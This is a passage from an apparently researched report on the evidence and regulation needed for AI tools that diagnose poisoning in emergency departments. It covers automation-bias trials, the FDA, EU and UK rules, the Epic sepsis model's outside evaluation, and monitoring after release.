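| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

#### Language models that give wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got error-free recommendations, and the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

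The first group named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, including three where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors in the second group's advice lowered its accuracy by about 29 percentage points on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger.

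The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows that clinicians did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not how much worse they did than they would have with no advice. The table of mammogram ratings also lacks a comparison without AI. Some clinicians would have made the AI's mistake on their own, especially if it was an easy one to make.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some, chosen at random. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not.

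Most of the matching errors would therefore probably have happened anyway. The remaining 17 points may reflect automation bias, but the result is also compatible with no automation bias (p = 0.09). A study that counted every matching error as automation bias would have made the problem look about three times as large.

#### Trials in which assisted doctors did better

In the same experiment, doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The right one was on their list in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a clear benefit. Their first diagnosis was also right more often with the assistant (57.0% against 47.8%), but that difference could be due to chance.

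The cases were deliberately hard, and the unassisted doctors could not use any reference sources, which favours the assistant. An emergency physician who can phone a poison centre would be a much tougher comparison. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the assistant.

*Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) describes another randomised trial in which doctors with a chatbot made better decisions about patient care than doctors without one, but also spent more time on each case. In the Spanish experiment, consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant. A family doctor can usually spare the extra time, but a physician treating a patient who is barely breathing may not be able to.

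There is less evidence from real care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, checked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. A program trained to tell the assisted doctors' notes from other doctors' notes did little better than guessing. This suggests there was little copying, but the trial didn't include planted errors in the chatbot's output, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught them.

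### Rare errors from a consistent tool

A physician using a tool that is right 99 times in 100 gets very little practice at catching its mistakes. If the tool also gives the same answer every time for the same case, asking again won't reveal a mistake. Rare, repeated errors may therefore be the hardest to catch, but the experiments support only part of this argument.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
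| Wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate | Tested repeatedly |
| Clinicians follow wrong advice after a run of correct advice | Tested with mammograms, but with no group that skipped the correct run |
| Clinicians catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer | Inferred; in the experiments with planted errors, about a quarter to a half of the advice was wrong |
| Clinicians catch fewer errors when the tool always repeats them | Inferred; none of these experiments varied the tool's consistency |

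However, staff may catch consistent errors more easily than random ones, because they can learn the pattern. If a tool always mistakes insecticide poisoning for an opioid overdose, for example, they can learn to distrust an overdose diagnosis in farm workers. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study each saw only three predictions from a biased model, too few to notice a rule about age.

However, clinicians can learn the pattern only if they find out when the tool was wrong, and emergency physicians often never hear what a patient had taken. I suspect that consistency helps in radiology departments that follow up their cases and hurts in emergency departments that don't.

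A simulation could test how a tool's error rate and the consistency of its answers affect whether physicians catch its mistakes. Each physician would diagnose 100 cases with a tool that was wrong on either two or 20 of them. The last few cases would include the same insecticide poisoning for everyone, which the tool would mislabel "opioid". If asked again, the tool would always repeat "opioid" for half of the physicians in each group and sometimes switch to the correct answer, "cholinergic", for the other half. The researchers would then compare how many physicians in each of the four groups gave atropine, the antidote.

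### Explanations, warnings and loss of skill

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether showing physicians the reasons for a tool's diagnosis would help them notice when those reasons were bad. They highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had led to each prediction. With the biased models, physicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points without the highlighting and 9.1 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

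Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found more hopeful results in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in one format: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The gains from the other two formats were smaller and could be due to chance.

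Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors. Their own figures, pooled here across cases with right and wrong explanations, don't support that very well:

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 89% | 28% |
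| List of five | 65% | 75% to 88% | 78% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 92% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw no explanation. They still did better, partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, and partly because they accepted more of its right answers. They followed a right diagnosis slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%), so they were probably not checking the explanation closely. That is a concern for a model like DeToxR, whose explanations sometimes include made-up findings that support its answer.

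The result for lists matters more for poisoning, because a short list of possibilities would otherwise be the best answer to a hard case. The 78% may be too pessimistic, since it comes from only seven cases and radiologists working alone might have made many of the same mistakes. But a hospital should not assume that physicians who read "opioid most likely, insecticide possible" will consider insecticide. It has to observe whether they check for the sweating and excess saliva that insecticide poisoning can cause.

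#### Warnings and training

Warnings have a poor record in emergency departments. One physician told Glauser that closing the pop-ups in a patient's record was "like a sword fight". If a warning about insecticide appeared for every drowsy patient, clinicians would soon be closing it too. A warning that appeared only when a patient had small pupils and either a slow heartbeat or wet skin would be rarer and might get more attention, but that also needs testing.

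Training in the limits of AI did not prevent the harm in the Pakistan trial. Both groups of doctors had the same 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

*Humans Make More Mistakes* (Shahaf, 2026) reports from a conference in Israel that the developer of SHAKED has suggested a different safeguard, leaving one step of each decision for the doctor to complete alone. For a poisoned patient, the software could display a diagnosis only after the doctor had recorded the pupils, skin and heart rate. This would take seconds, and the recorded signs would be available to a toxicologist if the case were referred to one.

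#### Losing the ability to work without the tool

The same developer fears that doctors' own reasoning will deteriorate. In emergency medicine, most of the evidence for this is opinion. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* attributes the warnings about trainees largely to viewpoint and survey papers.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for finding polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall is a reason to look for skill loss, but it doesn't prove it, because other things may have changed over the same months. A hospital could look for skill loss by having its physicians diagnose a few simulated poisonings without its AI tool every six months, but it would need the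 first results before the tool arrived, for comparison.

### What a poisoning trial should measure

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage in emergency and acute care. Four studies of adult emergency patients had a pooled AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical illness or deterioration, so the models were good at ranking patients by risk. There was little evidence on how the models performed at the cut-offs where staff would act, whether their predicted risks were calibrated, how well they worked in other hospitals, or whether patients fared better.

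Using assumed rates, the review estimates that AI triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. That is three or four extra false alarms for each extra patient caught, which most emergency departments would probably accept. Nobody has observed these results in practice.

*AI as an intervention* argues that developers should start from the patient outcome they want and work backwards. Deaths from poisoning in hospital are too rare to be the main outcome of most trials, but several other outcomes are close to what the tool is supposed to change:

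| Outcome | What researchers would count | How it could mislead by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Time to antidote | Minutes from arrival to the first dose, in patients who needed one | It improves if physicians give naloxone to everyone |
| Wrong antidote | Doses that toxicologists later judge to have been inappropriate | It improves if physicians stop giving antidotes |
| Missed poisoning | Poisonings that nobody had considered within, say, four hours | It improves if physicians suspect poison in every patient |
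| Missed other illness | Brain bleeds and infections first treated as poisoning | It improves if physicians rarely diagnose poisoning |
| Calls to a poison centre | Calls per 100 patients, separately for simple and hard cases | Fewer calls may save time on simple cases but be dangerous on hard ones |

The toxicologists who judge these outcomes should not know which patients' physicians had the tool. Physicians in the comparison group should be free to phone a poison centre.

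Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed poisonings from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. For a fall from 4% to 2%, that is about 1,140 per group. Randomising whole hospitals raises the number, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results. With 100 patients per hospital and a slight similarity (a correlation of 0.01), the requirement roughly doubles, to about 4,500 patients in some 45 hospitals.

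If 3% of those patients had insecticide poisoning, each group would include about 68 of them. A trial of that size could show that physicians miss fewer poisonings overall with the tool, but 68 cases could easily be too few to show that they miss more insecticide poisonings. To detect that, researchers would still need simulated cases, or hospitals in farming regions where such poisonings are common.

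## What regulators need to see, before and after release

Few developers will pay for a trial with thousands of poisoned patients unless a regulator asks for one. A regulator can ask only if the tool is legally a medical device, which depends on what the tool is for and how quickly the physician has to act.

### When US law treats decision support as a medical device

US law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets all four conditions that Congress added in 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies them in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

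| Condition | What it means for poisoning | The night-shift tool |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors | Typed vital signs are acceptable; a continuous feed from a heart monitor or a photograph of a pill is not | Meets it if the physician types in the signs |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Symptoms, history and single test results all count | Meets it |
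| It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it | A list of possible poisons is acceptable; a single diagnosis usually is not | Depends on the answer |
| It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so as not to rely mainly on the software | The physician needs an explanation and the time to read it | Fails |

The first condition excludes some published poisoning tools. Yong and colleagues describe a model that uses an electrocardiogram to detect poisoning by the heart medicine digoxin, with an AUC of 0.929. Because the model analyses a heart tracing, it would be a medical device no matter how much time the physician had.

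The third condition has an exception. The FDA normally regards software that gives one specific diagnosis as directing the physician. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that may give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

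This is close to the distinction between simple and hard cases. A tool could answer "opioid" for the man with pinpoint pupils and a syringe, but it would have to list insecticide as well for the man with the damp shirt. To follow the rule, the software would need a reliable gate to tell the two kinds of patient apart. The guidance also does not specify how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate, as National Law Review points out.

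For poisoning, the fourth condition settles the question. In the FDA's view, a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. A decision about a man breathing six times a minute would surely be time-critical. The FDA moved this time test from the third condition to the fourth on 6 January 2026 and deleted some leftover wording on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that the overall approach is the same and that the FDA still hasn't defined "time critical".

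One of the FDA's examples of regulated software assesses the likelihood of digoxin poisoning from a patient's symptoms, earlier diagnosis and blood digoxin level. It recommends the antidote for patients at high risk. The night-shift tool would be a medical device for similar reasons, even if it returned a list.

However, the conditions depend on what the developer intends the software for. The same program might not be regulated if the developer sold it to toxicologists for reviewing cases the next day. Glauser also found that some emergency physicians consult general-purpose chatbots, depending on their own tolerance for risk. Physicians may therefore be using tools that no regulator has reviewed.

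### What the FDA asks developers to show

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft, gives the most detailed account of the evidence the FDA wants. The agency aims to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

The draft says that test data should generally come from hospitals that did not supply the training data, and suggests at least three US sites in different regions. DeToxR would not meet either recommendation, because its developers trained and tested it on patients from one hospital in Munich.

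Developers who use clinicians' opinions as the reference answer should report how many clinicians took part, what information they saw and how much they disagreed. They should also describe the uncertainty in the reference answer and explain how they handled unclear cases. The FDA also asks for separate results for relevant groups of patients. For a tool that diagnoses poisoning, people exposed to insecticide would be an obvious group.

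In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no requirements. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

The FDA's discussion paper proposes assessing generative AI medical devices somewhat as doctors are assessed, with standard tests followed by checks under realistic conditions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, lists ten areas for the tests. One is whether a device handles repeated runs, paraphrases and changes in the order of the input. Another is false confidence about contested information, which counts as a safety failure.

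The FDA also asks whether a tool is riskier when a generalist uses it than when a specialist does, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In poisoning cases it probably is, because a physician without a toxicologist is less likely to spot the tool's mistakes, though that physician also has the most to gain from it.

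Regulators have little experience with generative AI devices. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, although Innolitics names one, UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation, with a fixed protocol behind it. A poisoning tool could work the same way: a language model would pick out the signs from an ambulance report, the physician would confirm them, and fixed rules would suggest the treatment. This would make the tool easier to test, but the rules would still have to be right, and Tak's rules were often wrong on hard cases.

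### Europe and Britain

The European Union regulates diagnostic software under two laws. The older one, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, classifies software by the harm that a decision based on it could cause.

| Worst likely result of a decision based on the software | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible harm | III |
| Serious deterioration, or surgery | IIb |
| Other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |

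A tool whose wrong answer could deprive a patient of atropine seems to belong in class III. Devices in that class normally need a clinical investigation, and an independent organisation called a notified body has to approve them. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes that could put some software in a lower class.

Hospitals that build a tool for their own patients are exempt from most of these rules, provided no equivalent product on the market would meet the need and they don't pass the tool to another organisation. ToxNet might qualify, since its developers expect it to be useful only to the poison centre whose data trained it. The exemption makes local tools easier to introduce, but it also means nobody outside the hospital has to check them first.

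The newer law, the AI Act, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most medical devices that use AI, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*. Developers have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and tell users how accurate the system is. They also have to design it so that people can oversee it, and the Act specifically mentions that those people should be aware of automation bias.

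Most of these duties do not apply yet, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The deadline for medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

For systems that the Act lists by purpose, the duties begin on 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. These include systems for emergency triage of patients. A poisoning tool that also ranks patients by urgency might therefore have to comply eight months earlier than one that only suggests a diagnosis. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their developers significantly change the design, which gives developers a reason to release early.

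Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after release and report serious incidents. British and American regulators are still developing rules designed for generative AI and discussed that work at a conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### Do any of these rules require stability?

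No binding rule in the United States, the EU or Britain sets a maximum flip rate or requires separate results for cases that divide experts. Several texts come close to one or the other:

| Text | Legal force | Nearest to a stability requirement | Nearest to separate results for hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Design must ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance" suited to the intended use | None |
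| EU AI Act | Binding on medical devices from August 2028 | Systems must "perform consistently" in accuracy and robustness | Performance for specific groups of people, where appropriate |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Not binding | None | Tell users about groups with "untested or highly variable algorithm performance" |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Draft | Evidence that the device "performs predictably and reliably in the target population" | Disagreement among clinicians, and a plan for unclear reference answers |
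| FDA discussion paper | None | Repeated runs, paraphrases and input order | False confidence about contested information |

The EU's repeatability requirement is the strongest of these because it is already law. But it sets no numerical threshold, and a developer could report near-perfect repeatability by running the model at a temperature of zero without learning anything about the hard cases.

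The FDA's phrase "highly variable algorithm performance" most likely refers to accuracy that differs between groups of patients, rather than to unstable predictions. The discussion paper's test for false confidence would be more useful. A tool that answered "opioid" with high confidence for the man with the damp shirt should fail that test, even if it gave the same answer every time.

None of the texts covers how often stable answers are right, which is the more important question. Requiring separate results for hard cases would add little work for many developers. Under the draft, developers whose reference answers come from clinicians are already expected to measure how much those clinicians disagree. They would only have to use the same answers to split the accuracy figures between simple and hard cases.

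### What reporting standards add

Researchers have agreed on several checklists of what a study of medical AI should report. Journals often ask for them, and they cover some of what the law leaves out.

| Checklist | Type of study | Examples of what it asks researchers to report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Models that predict a diagnosis or outcome | Accuracy with confidence intervals, including for key groups of patients |
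| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Language models in health care | Model version, prompts, settings such as temperature, and the consistency of outputs |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Tests of diagnostic accuracy | How researchers chose the reference answer and handled unclear results |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | First small studies with clinicians using the tool | How often clinicians agreed with the tool, its errors, and how use changed with experience |

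TRIPOD-LLM is the reporting guideline most relevant to stability. If Zhu and colleagues had followed it closely in their study of ward-round records, readers would have expected them to report whether a second run gave the same diagnosis. STARD-AI matters more for hard cases, because it covers the unclear results that evaluators are tempted to drop.

The checklists mainly help a hospital or regulator see which tests the developer skipped. They can't make a weak tool safe, because a study can satisfy every item and still report a flip rate of 40%.

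### A sepsis model that hospitals adopted before outsiders tested it

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, made the sepsis tool that treated antibiotic orders as a sign of infection. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when Wong and colleagues published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They measured an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

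| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model gave an alert | 6,971 |
| Patient had sepsis and model gave an alert | 843 |
| Same, and clinicians had not given antibiotics in time | 183 |

The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. Alerts are most useful for patients with sepsis whom clinicians have not treated in time, but only one alert in 38 was for such a patient.

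Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model, as hospitals do before using it. The two sides had also defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap. A more basic problem is that the model seems to have detected mainly what doctors already suspected. In a later study at the same university, by Kamran and colleagues in 2024, the AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before clinicians had ordered a blood culture, it was close to 0.5, no better than chance.

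In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model to rely less on antibiotic orders and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Under the FDA's current guidance, software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a medical device, and in 2024 the agency authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis. But no regulator had required an outside test before hospitals adopted Epic's model. A tool for diagnosing poisoning could also reach patients without an outside test if a hospital software supplier added it to a product hospitals already had.

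### Monitoring after release

A tool that passes every test can still become unsafe if the poisons or the software changes. Hospitals need different methods to detect each kind of change.

#### When the drug supply changes

In May 2024, hospitals in Chicago treated a cluster of overdoses involving medetomidine, a veterinary sedative mixed into street opioids. Medetomidine slows the heart, and naloxone does not reverse its effects. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention described the cluster in 2025.

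A patient who has taken fentanyl and medetomidine together can have small pupils, slow breathing and a slow heart rate, which would otherwise be a reason to suspect insecticide poisoning. Even if the software works as its developers intended, a tool trained on older records might start warning of insecticide poisoning in ordinary street overdoses, and a fixed rule that sends every patient with an unexpectedly slow heart rate to a specialist could overwhelm the poison centre.

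Laboratory results take too long to rely on alone, so hospitals also need faster signs that the tool is going wrong. They could track how often the tool defers, which classes it names and how many records lack a pupil size. They could also count how many patients fail to improve after naloxone when the tool has answered "opioid". That count is available within minutes, but a patient who has also taken a sedative may not wake up even when "opioid" is right.

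#### When the software changes

A developer may update its own tool, and the supplier of the underlying language model may also change that model, possibly without telling anyone. As Arnold & Porter explain, developers can agree on a plan with the FDA for changes they can foresee. The plan allows certain updates without a new application. Changes by an outside supplier are harder to plan for, and the FDA has asked for comments on how developers should detect them.

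Innolitics has proposed rerunning a fixed set of tests every night. The hospital would then need a limit on changed answers that allows for ordinary variation. If it uses 300 cases and 1% of the answers normally differ from the stored ones, three answers will change on an average night. An alarm set at eight changes would go off by chance about four times a year, while one set at ten would do so about once every two or three years. A change that would withhold an antidote should lead to a review even if the total is below the limit.

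Developers should not see the fixed test cases, because they could tune the software to pass them. The hospital should also replace some of the cases each year. Even then, the test can't detect a change in the drug supply, because the patients in it never take anything new.

#### When to switch the tool off

Hospitals should decide before release what would make them withdraw the tool, because it is harder to agree on a limit once staff depend on it. Suppose a tool may make dangerous errors in at most 0.1% of cases, and the hospital checks 1,000 answers against stored blood samples and the opinion of toxicologists. It could withdraw the tool after four dangerous errors. A tool just within the permitted rate would reach that limit only about 2% of the time. One with five times the permitted rate would reach it about 73% of the time, so even an audit this large would miss the problem about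 a quarter of the time.

A hospital that audited 70 patients a year would need 14 years to reach 1,000. Many hospitals would have to share their results, with one organisation responsible for adding them up. The actions could look like this, although the limits are only illustrations:

| What the hospital finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ten or more changed answers in 300 fixed cases | Returns to the previous version and investigates |
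| Naloxone fails much more often than usual in patients with the answer "opioid" | Warns physicians and sends blood samples for urgent analysis |
| One missed insecticide poisoning | Reviews it at once and looks for similar patients |
| Four dangerous errors in 1,000 audited answers, counted across hospitals | Switches the tool off |

Returning to the previous version is possible only if the supplier still offers it, so the hospital's contract should guarantee that.

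#### Less evidence before release, more after

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly that it should, because a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The change would save money for the companies that Innolitics advises.

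Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more cautious. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed such an exchange, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. Lenz also points out that current quality rules require new checks when a developer changes the design, but the performance of generative AI may drift without a distinct change.

For poisoning, the exchange would currently be a bad one because hospitals often never learn what a patient took. A regulator could reasonably consider it once hospitals have a working system for storing samples and getting expert review, but a promise to build one after release would not be enough.

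### The evidence an emergency poisoning tool would need

The numbers in the table below are demanding but not unrealistic. The minimum of 3,000 simple cases comes from applying the rule of three to a 0.1% limit on dangerous errors. If three toxicologists each spent three minutes on every case, sorting and diagnosing them all would take 450 hours in total. Poison centres hold far more than 3,000 records, although many lack a reliable reference answer. Insecticide poisoning cases would be harder to collect, so the minimum for them is lower and the permitted error rate is higher.

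The last column covers Tak, ToxNet, the Florida model, DeToxR and the general-purpose models that researchers have tested on poisonings. An asterisk marks a minimum proposed here, which no regulator has set.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Defensible minimum | Does any published tool meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is safe on simple cases | Cases that toxicologists diagnosed separately, with results for each class of poison | No dangerous errors in 3,000 cases, including 300 of insecticide poisoning* | No; Tak's test had 300 simulated patients in total |
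| Its answers are stable | Repeated runs and harmless rewording, with simple and hard cases reported separately | 300 hard cases, ten runs each; at most 5% of pairs of runs differ in a way that changes treatment* | No; none has a published flip rate for hard cases |
| Its stable answers on hard cases are right | Hard cases that laboratory results and the patient's course later settled | Enough cases to show with 95% confidence that right answers are more often stable than wrong ones* | No |
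| It sends hard cases to a specialist | The share of hard cases that the gate lets the tool answer | None of 60 hard cases gets past the gate, which supports a rate below 5%* | No |
| It works in other hospitals | Tests on patients from places that supplied no training data | Three sites in different regions, as the FDA's draft suggests for the United States | No; the Florida model comes closest, with a test in Lyon |
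| Physicians treat patients better with it | A silent trial, then a randomised comparison with physicians who can phone a poison centre | Fewer missed poisonings and no increase in wrong antidotes, plus simulated insecticide cases* | No |
| It stays safe after release | Fixed cases rerun for every version, audits with stored blood, and shared results | Written limits for withdrawal, and an audit already running on the first day of use* | No |
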